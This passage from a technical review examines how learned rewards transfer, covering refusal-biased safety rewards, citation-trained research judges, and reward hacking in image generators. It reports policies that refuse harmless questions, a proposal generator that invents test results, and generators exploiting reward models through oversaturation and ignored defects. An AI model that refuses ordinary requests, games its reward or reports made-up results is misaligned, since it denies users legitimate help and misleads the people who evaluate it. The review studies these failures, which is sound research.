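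A simple calculation shows how much depends on the prompts. Suppose the training reward gives 1 for any refusal and 0 for any answer, while the held-out reward gives 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. One policy refuses everything, and the other refuses only harmful requests:

| Harmful prompts | Refuses everything: training reward | Refuses everything: held-out reward | Refuses only harmful requests: training reward | Refuses only harmful requests: held-out reward |
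|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

If every prompt is harmful, the two policies behave identically, so even a perfect held-out judge can't tell them apart. Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the clean held-out comparison. It is reasonable for ranking training methods but poorly suited to finding needless refusals. Even so, one of their BeaverTails examples looks like a needless refusal. When told to be 100% harmless, the policy refused to say which animals one can hunt for fun. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it listed common game animals and advised the user to check local laws and licences.

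When scored with the held-out rewards, MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a policy to produce outputs that match reward values given in the prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method had fitted the particular reward models rather than the objectives those models were meant to measure.

They also took a policy trained to balance harmlessness and helpfulness and told it to balance humour and helpfulness instead. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the original model's under the same instructions. This suggests that the policy had learned to follow stated weightings in general. Some of the effect may come from length, though, because the humour reward favours brief, casual replies and refusals are also brief.

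### Preferences stated in the prompt

A reward can also fail to adjust when users want different styles of answer. *RMGAP*, published in May 2026, tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses to the same request. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four, and paraphrased that prompt twice. In one set, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

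Each response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so a reward model that ignored the stated preference and always ranked the four responses the same way would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward model configurations got 70.0% of pairs right, which shows that rewards adapt to the preference stated in the prompt. But no configuration picked the best response more than 49.3% of the time.

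Some learned rewards barely adapt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's own probabilities can then serve as a reward. Used this way, the DPO policy Tulu 3 ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly and picked the best response 31.1% of the time. An ordinary reward model built on the same base scored 62.7% and 39.3%.

Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking. The most accurate dedicated reward model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of the prompt 58% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter language model, prompted to rank all four at once, did so only 16% of the time, despite being about as accurate.

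RMGAP wouldn't detect the yogurt problem. Its safety questions look dangerous but are harmless, and its developers removed responses that contained refusals. It therefore tests which style of answer a reward scores higher, not whether the reward scores refusals above answers. Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, and the benchmark involves no policy training.

### Combining preferences with attribute scores

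Training a reward model on detailed ratings as well as comparisons can make it less dependent on a single kind of comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two outputs on one language model in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026). The first is a preference score trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second predicts separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and is trained with squared error. Both losses update the shared model, so its internal representation has to support both tasks.

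Zhang and colleagues then used this reward to optimise a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a dataset not used to train the reward, and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The joint reward led to clearly higher scores than the alternatives under both PPO and best-of-n with n up to 405. A rival method that adds a text-generation loss improved under PPO but got worse under best-of-n as selection grew stronger. Another, which separates quality from length, did the reverse. Training the preference and attribute models separately and averaging their scores worked under PPO, but did worse than the preference model alone under best-of-n.

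Using only the joint model's preference score worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from the shared representation. The result is promising, but the check is itself a learned reward and may share biases with the reward being tested.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average attribute score r_m has a lower bound in terms of the preference score r_s:

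r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε, with c and ε constant across all prompts and responses.

This is only a weak guarantee that a high preference score implies good attributes. The proof assumes that the model's internal features are bounded, which bounds both scores, so an inequality of this form always holds if ε is large enough. It is informative only when ε is small and c is clearly positive. The bound also covers only predicted attributes, and those predictions can be wrong.

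The theorem also assumes that, overall, the features that distinguish preferred responses are associated with higher attribute ratings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for general preference data. It could fail on red-teaming data, where the preferred response is often a refusal, which a rater might well score low for helpfulness.

### What transfer means when objectives conflict

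Lee and colleagues found that their two rewards ranked 26% of pairs the same way. If two objectives agreed that often, a reward that captured the first perfectly would score 26% on the second. A below-chance score on the second objective can therefore indicate an accurate reward, and better data on the first won't raise it. The same applies to other conflicts, such as between pleasing users and telling them the truth when they enjoy flattery. A combined reward needs to learn which objective should take priority on which prompts, and comparisons on either objective alone don't contain that information.

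The yogurt question involves no such conflict, because a normal answer is both helpful and harmless. A reward that prefers a refusal there is wrong. An overall agreement rate of 26% mixes real conflicts with errors of this kind, which may be why it is almost identical on two datasets where refusals have very different consequences. To separate the two, developers need to test on prompts where both objectives favour the same response. For a policy trained to be harmless, that means checking whether it still answers harmless questions well.

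## A reward learned from citations, tested on peer review and on new research ideas

Citations, like forum votes, provide free comparisons, here between papers on similar subjects. But developers want a reward trained on citations to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and that can take years to become clear.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They then used it as the reward for a policy, Scientific Thinker, which proposes new research ideas. The first stage tests scorer transfer and the second tests policy transfer. Scientific Judge did well on peer-review scores and online attention, neither of which it had trained on. Only other language models assessed Scientific Thinker's ideas, and nobody carried any of them out.

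### Predicting which paper has more citations

Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. A Bradley-Terry reward model would instead give each paper a score. Tong and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

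They trained eight open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after training for the two main ones. ICLR is a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Altmetric scores the attention a paper gets on social media and in news, blogs, patents and policy documents.

| Test | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers | 1,000 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
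| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| Citations, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 58.1 → 68.9 | 69.7 → 76.4 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Altmetric attention | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |

The best judge scored 82.7% on held-out papers, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking without special training. On 1,000 pairs that difference is within sampling error, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. Training on citations thus made a much smaller model about as accurate as a frontier model at this task.

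A judge can score well on older papers by recalling what later happened to them. In one example, Scientific Judge picked a 2015 paper on quantum computing partly because its algorithm "has been implemented in numerous experimental platforms", which nobody could have known in 2015. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues separately examined 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after Qwen had released both base models. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, about as much as on the full set.

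Transfer across fields was partial. Training the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science raised its accuracy on physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when it trained on all fields. On biology preprints, accuracy rose by 5.6 points, or nine more correct pairs out of 160.

### Credit only for consistent answers

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses independently each time scores 25%, one that always answers "A" scores 0%, and one that picks a paper at random but sticks to its choice scores 50%.

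The scores in the table therefore mix two abilities, knowing which paper is better and giving the same answer twice. When a model's choice flips with the order, it is right once and wrong once. This gives a simple relationship:

ordinary accuracy = reported accuracy + F/2,

where ordinary accuracy is the average over the two orders and F is the share of pairs on which the choice flips.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 1.6% to 73.7% on the ICLR pairs. If it flipped its answer on nearly every pair before training, its ordinary accuracy was already about 50%, and most of the 72-point gain would come from greater consistency. But ordinary accuracy also rose, from at most 50.8% to at least 73.7%.

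The 30-billion-parameter model's gain on ICLR is harder to interpret. Its reported accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% with training, but its ordinary accuracy could have been anywhere from 76.8% to 88.4% before and from 88.5% to 94.3% after. The gain in ordinary accuracy could therefore be as small as 0.1 points or as large as 17.5. On the Altmetric pairs, ordinary accuracy could even have fallen slightly. These low extremes are unlikely, since they would require that the untrained model never picked the wrong paper in both orders. But Tong and colleagues don't report how often the choices flipped with the order, so it's unclear how much of the gain is better judgement.

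Consistency is useful in a judge, but it carries over to any new metric, whether or not the judge has learned what that metric rewards, so it can look like transfer. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-32B did no worse across all fields when trained on computer science alone (81.8%) than when trained on every field (81.5%).

### Causes that the metrics share

The ICLR test used review scores, a different metric from citations, but its pairs were easy to judge. Tong and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest in each year. The median score gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In the printed example, a theoretical paper on graph neural networks with perfect scores is paired with a rejected paper on a sentiment lexicon for Amharic. An accuracy of 88.5% on such pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on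 pairs of decent submissions.

That example also suggests that the judge had information about which metric it was predicting, because its reasoning considers which paper ICLR 2020 would be more likely to accept. The judge may have adapted its criteria using what it had already learned about ICLR, which is plausible given the untrained model's 76.8%. Some test papers may also have been in the judge's training data, since many ICLR papers appear on arXiv and the description of the test set includes no step to remove duplicates.

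The Altmetric test is closer to the training data. Tong and colleagues built its pairs by rematching papers from the citation test pairs, where each paper had been paired with one that had far more or far fewer citations. Many of the new pairs probably still match a highly cited paper with a rarely cited one. Tong and colleagues don't report how often the more cited paper in these pairs also got more attention, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy came from predicting citations alone.

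Reviews, attention and citations also share causes, since a paper on a fashionable topic from a famous laboratory tends to do well on all three. Scientific Judge includes such cues in its stated reasons. It correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper on extracting structured information from text, and gave "brand power" as one reason. It preferred a report on training language models by reinforcement learning to a formally verified method from a smaller field because the first topic was more popular. These cues are useful for predicting citations but irrelevant to whether an idea is sound.

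Tong and colleagues ran two controls for this. One used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. The other used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were similar according to a text-embedding model. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both, so fame and broad topic can't explain the whole gain. But the controls use the same scoring rule, so some of the gain may again come from consistency. Two papers can also count as similar when only one covers the part of the topic that is about to become popular.

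A small test from late 2025 suggests that citations are hard to predict from papers' core ideas when the topic is nearly fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared 38 papers that proposed reinforcement learning algorithms for improving reasoning. When given only a short statement of each paper's core idea, all three were about equally poor at predicting how fast the papers gathered citations. When Gemini read the full introductions and methods instead, its ranking correlated with the true one at about 0.5. The papers were few and all fairly successful, which makes ranking them harder. Still, the result fits the view that much of what predicts citations comes from the topic and the presentation.

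Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, train models on which tier of journal accepted a paper rather than on citations. They point out that citations arrive late and depend on the venue's prestige. Tong and colleagues paired papers by date and subfield, which partly corrects for the delay but not for venue prestige.

### Using the judge to train an idea generator

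The second stage trained Scientific Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. It read each paper's title and abstract and wrote eight proposals for a follow-up. The 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge then compared all 28 pairs of proposals for each paper. Each proposal's GRPO reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then compared the trained policy's proposals with those of the same model before training, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of comparisons on 200 new papers from the same months and 83.0% on 200 papers from August to December. The 4-billion-parameter policy won 76.5% and 76.0% on the same two sets.

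In the most informative comparison, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with the plain Qwen3-4B model, which had not been trained on citations, in place of Scientific Judge. They kept everything else the same, including the algorithm, papers, prompts and evaluators. The resulting 30-billion-parameter policy still beat the starting model 73.0% of the time on papers from the same months and 70.5% of the time on later ones. Using Scientific Judge raised these win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 points, which can be attributed to training the judge on citations. With 200 papers in each test, these differences are about two and three standard errors.

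A policy no better than its starting point would win 50% of the time. The untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points above that level on the first set of papers, and for 20.5 of the 33 on the second. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising proposals for a language model's guesses of their citation counts, which required no citation data.

Even the remaining difference may come from the judge's consistency, which training also improved, rather than its taste. The tournament shows each pair of proposals in only one order, so a judge that is sensitive to order awards some wins based on position. A more consistent judge gives a less noisy reward, so a policy learns faster from it even if the judge's preferences are the same. Tong and colleagues could separate the two explanations by having the untrained judge compare each pair in both orders.

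Like the training judge, the evaluators were asked which paper has the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues report that the evaluators' majority vote is right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But a different question could have produced a different winner. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated ICLR papers for their potential to disrupt a field. Those ratings were worse than chance at identifying the papers most cited within ICLR.

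Accuracy on real papers also doesn't guarantee accuracy on proposals. The prompt called for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and typical abstracts report results, so both the trained and the untrained policy made results up. One proposal from Scientific Thinker claims that tests in mathematics, coding and science confirmed the benefits of a method called UG-VR, but nobody had run those tests. Scientific Judge trained on papers whose claims of success are usually based on some actual work, whereas a policy can add such claims without doing any.

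All three evaluators chose UG-VR over the untrained policy's proposal. According to the published summary of their reasons, Gemini called it "better-branded", while GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 judged it easier for other researchers to adopt. None of these reasons concerns whether the method would work, and the training judge may neglect that question too.

Tong and colleagues also compared Scientific Thinker with the models used as evaluators. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro, up from 37.5%, 33.0% and 20.5% before training. It seems likely that the policy had learned to write in the style these evaluators associate with highly cited abstracts, which its opponents hadn't been trained to do. It is possible, though it seems less likely, that training on 4,000 papers made a modest open model better than GPT-5.2 at choosing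 research.

### How well model judges match researchers

How much the 81.5% win rate means depends partly on how closely language models agree with researchers about unpublished ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who assessed AI-generated hypotheses about questions from their own recent papers. No untrained judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The judges rated nearly everything as fairly good, while the scientists were harsh on weak ideas. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own.

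Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than other reviewers did. But a reward trained on only one of novelty, feasibility and probability of being true transferred poorly to the other two. Any reward learned from a single measure of research, as Scientific Judge's is, may have the same problem.

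Newer judges agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 ideas correlated with those of three experts at 0.59, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 between its best three judges and the average of two experts, and 0.56 between the two experts. It concludes that model judges are a reasonable proxy. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because the average is less noisy than either expert's scores. A third expert who correlated with each of the first two at 0.56 would correlate with their average at about 0.63.

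Model judges have the most trouble assessing whether an idea would work. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the only dimension on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI proposals. The best model judge agreed with the scientists 72.6% of the time on overall quality, but judges did notably worse on feasibility. Bao and colleagues' results differ somewhat, since their judges agreed with scientists most on whether a hypothesis was likely to be true.

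Proposals by AI systems seem to be weakest on the same point. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts judged the AI proposals to be worse than the human papers, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weaker ideas rather than opportunities researchers had missed.

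The closest thing to a human test of Scientific Thinker is a similar system with a different source of preferences. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had three language models and two PhD students each rate the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then tested every reward on every rater. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

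| Ratings used for testing | Reward from GPT-5.6 Terra | Reward from Gemini 3.7 Flash | Reward from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reward from PhD 1 | Reward from PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 76 | 77 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84 | 92 | 91 | 71 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 72 | 60 |
| PhD 1 | 67 | 60 | 54 | 77 | 75 |
| PhD 2 | 62 | 53 | 46 | 75 | 80 |

Rewards transferred well from one language model to another and from one student to the other, but much less well between language models and students. The rewards trained on language models' ratings had a literature review as input and the students' rewards did not, which may explain some of the gap. Two students are also a very small sample of researchers. Still, the table shows how three language models could all rate a policy as improved while researchers see little difference.

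Gu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each reward. The students compared their own policy's ideas with GPT-4.1's and preferred the policy's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 cases. If each choice were random, a combined total of at least 36 of 60 would occur about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the students didn't compare their policies with the untrained starting model. The results suggest policy transfer but don't establish it.

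Their reward had two safeguards. A separate model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise the score. Another model subtracted points for weaknesses such as infeasible plans or expected results presented as established. When Gu and colleagues removed the second safeguard from the policy trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's preferences, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. The policy without this safeguard had been trained to satisfy a model of Terra's preferences, yet Terra rarely preferred its ideas, so it likely exploited the reward model. Removing the neutral rewriting mattered less, with the full system winning 45 of 76 comparisons. Scientific Thinker's reward was the win rate alone, with neither safeguard.

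### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Matching expert opinion would be enough only if experts could tell in advance which ideas will succeed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 written by experts and 24 by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, could adjust experimental details but not the method, and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier ones for the ideas alone. All scores are out of 10:

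| Ideas | Stage | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human | After | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI | Before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI | After | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects these differences weren't significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure.

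The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When reviewers saw only an idea, they often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, but might not yield a paper at all if they failed. Once they saw the results, reviewers noticed weak baselines, methods that needed a lot of computation, and methods that barely improved on simple prompting. Six AI ideas had also included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

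Si and colleagues compared AI ideas with human ones, whereas Tong and colleagues compared two sets of AI ideas, whose scores might fall equally after execution. Scientific Thinker's ideas therefore wouldn't necessarily do worse than its starting model's. More relevantly, Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and that the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. If that holds more widely, a policy that learns to write more exciting proposals won't necessarily produce better research. However, the ideas in that study all concerned prompting techniques, and the AI ones came from a model that is now well out of date.

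A more recent experiment with current models also finds limited foresight. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments, forecast the outcomes, and rank the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Separate AI agents then attempted all of them, and three AI auditors judged their value. The models' first choices matched the auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. The results are real, although language models still judged their value.

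Si and colleagues suggested training reward models on the outcomes of past research instead of on opinions about it. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did this for machine learning in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of published methods that researchers had tested on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which method scored higher. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Before training, the model was right only 20 to 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

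That objection applies less to the comparison with GPT-5, and the judge also transferred to benchmarks outside language processing and to a test set that other researchers had built. Its training labels record which method worked better, and topic popularity and a famous laboratory's name affect that much less than they affect citations. But every method in the data was good enough to publish, and Mule and colleagues didn't use the judge to train an idea generator. Their result therefore shows that the judge's scoring transfers, but leaves open whether a policy could learn to write descriptions that merely sound like methods that work.

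## Image rewards tested on one another's metrics

A person can judge an image at a glance, while testing a research idea can take a hundred hours. Image generation also has many ready-made automatic judges, and researchers often train a generator on one and check the result with the others.

Most of these judges build on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIPScore uses CLIP directly to measure how well an image fits a prompt. HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and ImageReward is a related model fine-tuned the same way. The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is from the image alone. Grounding DINO (GDino) is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. Other judges, such as ORM and UnifiedReward, are language models that accept images. ORM estimates whether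 an image matches its prompt, and UnifiedReward also scores image quality.

### Training on one reward and tracking the rest

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with HPS, GDino or ORM as the only reward, and with HPS and GDino together. They tracked eight metrics over about 3,000 reinforcement learning steps.

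Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered GDino and ORM. Training on GDino or ORM raised the trained reward but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and a separate measure of image quality. In the larger of two Janus-Pro models, training on GDino also raised ORM. Metrics thus tended to rise together when they respond to the same features. HPS and the Aesthetic Score respond to colour and visual appeal, while GDino and ORM respond to recognisable objects.

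PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. PickScore and HPS were both trained on people's choices between images, so images that people generally liked more should have scored higher on both.

The images changed in the same directions. The HPS model produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, and its metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. The GDino and ORM models produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

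### A defect that every reward missed

One problem appeared under all four kinds of training. The images contained warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards hadn't prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had a visible defect. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

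| Judge | Accuracy | Scored the clean image higher | Scored the defective image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

Judges with similar accuracy failed in different ways. GDino mostly missed the defects, giving both images the same score in 71% of pairs, but when its scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 pairs. HPS never tied and was right about half the time. The Aesthetic Score scored the defective image higher more often than chance would easily explain, so training on it could make defects more common.

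Training can make a defect more common even if the judge neither rewards nor penalises it. Suppose training makes colours more vivid, which adds 1 point to each image's true quality, as people see it, and to every judge's score. It also distorts objects in an extra 30% of images, which takes 5 points off the true quality of each distorted image but doesn't change the judges' scores. Every judge's average rises by 1, while average true quality falls by 0.5. Adding more judges that miss the distortion would only make the improvement look better confirmed.

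Cross-checking did expose oversaturation, because GDino and ORM fell as HPS rose. It can't expose a defect that none of the judges penalises.

Hong and colleagues therefore built a judge called ArtifactReward. They asked an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. They improved the question's wording with an automatic search that used about 200 labelled examples. The judge was right on 80% of the pairs, but they describe no separate test set, so this figure may be somewhat inflated. The ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully during training on the other rewards.

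### Why the WISE scores rose

Some results in the same paper seem to contradict this account. On the WISE benchmark, every kind of training improved the smaller Janus-Pro model, which has about a billion parameters. The HPS run raised its score from 0.2783 to 0.3587.

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". The May 2024 version of GPT-4o reads the prompt and an explanation of it, then scores the image for consistency with the prompt (70% of the total), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%). *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) already refers to scoring with this version of GPT-4o as the legacy protocol.

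The results for the larger model, with about 7 billion parameters, are quite different:

| Model and training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| Smaller, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |
| Smaller, GDino | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.3293 |
| Smaller, HPS and GDino | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.3787 |
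| Larger, before | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| Larger, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
| Larger, GDino | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 | 0.4689 |
| Larger, HPS and GDino | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 | 0.5161 |

HPS training lowered the larger model's total score. Consistency and realism fell, and only aesthetics, the component closest to what HPS measures, rose. That gain seems to reflect a preference shared by HPS and GPT-4o, with little transfer beyond it.

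The smaller model's gain is harder to dismiss. Consistency accounts for 47% of it, aesthetics for 29% and realism for 24%. Training on GDino, which doesn't reward beauty, also raised all three. The smaller model started very low, though. GPT-4o initially gave at least half its images a consistency score of zero, so almost any training that made its subjects clearer and more recognisable could have helped.

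The image reward probably didn't teach the model much about the world. When Niu and colleagues replaced the indirect prompts with direct ones, such as "Carnation" instead of a plant often given on Mother's Day, the smaller model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.60. Much of its difficulty was inferring what to draw, which an image reward can do little to teach.

So the smaller model's gain probably comes partly from transfer and partly from the reward and the metric favoring similar images. EvalAlign scores give some reason for caution. EvalAlign uses a vision-language model fine-tuned on human ratings to judge how faithful an image is to reality and to its prompt. HPS training slightly lowered this score for both models, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854.

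Niu and colleagues report that their score agrees with human judgements better than other automatic metrics do. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with a Gemini or Qwen model also left the ranking of 13 generators almost unchanged. But these checks compare generators of very different strength, and a judge that ranks them well could still overrate a generator trained to make vivid images. Absolute scores are less stable than the ranking. Niu and colleagues gave the larger Janus-Pro model 0.35 before any extra training, whereas Hong and colleagues gave it 0.47, a gap bigger than any improvement in the table for that model.

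Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score GPT-4o gave the images from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. The aesthetics score fell for both models. The gain in realism is fairly convincing because both scores should have risen if GPT-4o had just rated the new images higher overall. It would be more convincing if people had also rated the trained models' images.

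### What people preferred as the penalty weakened

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) compared a reward's predictions with human preferences. They trained a fast image generator by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the steps that produce an image, with a KL penalty of strength β.

With a strong penalty, the preference predicted by the reward nearly matched human preference. As the penalty weakened, both rose, but predicted preference rose faster. Human preference peaked at β = 0.0001 and then fell, while predicted preference kept rising. Exploitation of the reward should produce this pattern, but the paper gives few details about the ratings behind the curve.

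Shekhar and Zhang also scored their generators on metrics not used in training. These are the results for training on HPS:

| Generator | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.01 | 21.18 | 0.02 | 0.254 |
| No penalty | 6.54 | 21.29 | 0.30 | 0.247 |
| KL penalty | 6.39 | 21.69 | 0.65 | 0.263 |

The generator trained without a penalty scores higher than the penalised one on Aesthetic Score but lower on PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore. Compared with its starting point, the unpenalised generator still improves on PickScore and ImageReward, and declines only on CLIPScore.

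In a separate study, ten people compared 300 pairs of images from the best ROCM generators and an earlier method. They preferred ROCM's images for general appeal under every reward, but its advantage in matching the prompt was modest. That advantage almost disappeared when the reward was the Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt. People mostly noticed improvements in the qualities each reward measures.

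### Replacing scores with comparisons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, tried to prevent exploitation by changing the reward used in GRPO. For each prompt, the generator FLUX.1-dev makes eight images, and a vision-language model compares every pair. An image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, as in the training of Scientific Thinker. The table compares this with training on ordinary scores. GenEval checks whether the right objects appear with the right counts, colours and positions. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image meets specific requirements in its prompt.

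| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | GenEval | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| HPS | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 67.3 | 63.6 |
| Pairwise win rate | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 70.5 | 69.5 |

HPS training made the images obviously worse by badly oversaturating them, yet PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, which Wang and colleagues treat as independent measures of quality, all rose. Only the scores on the two tests of prompt content fell.

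UnifiedReward is a clearer case of a defect that didn't show up in any cross-check. All five metrics rose, and its images probably did match their prompts better, but they also drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, which Wang and colleagues show in side-by-side examples.

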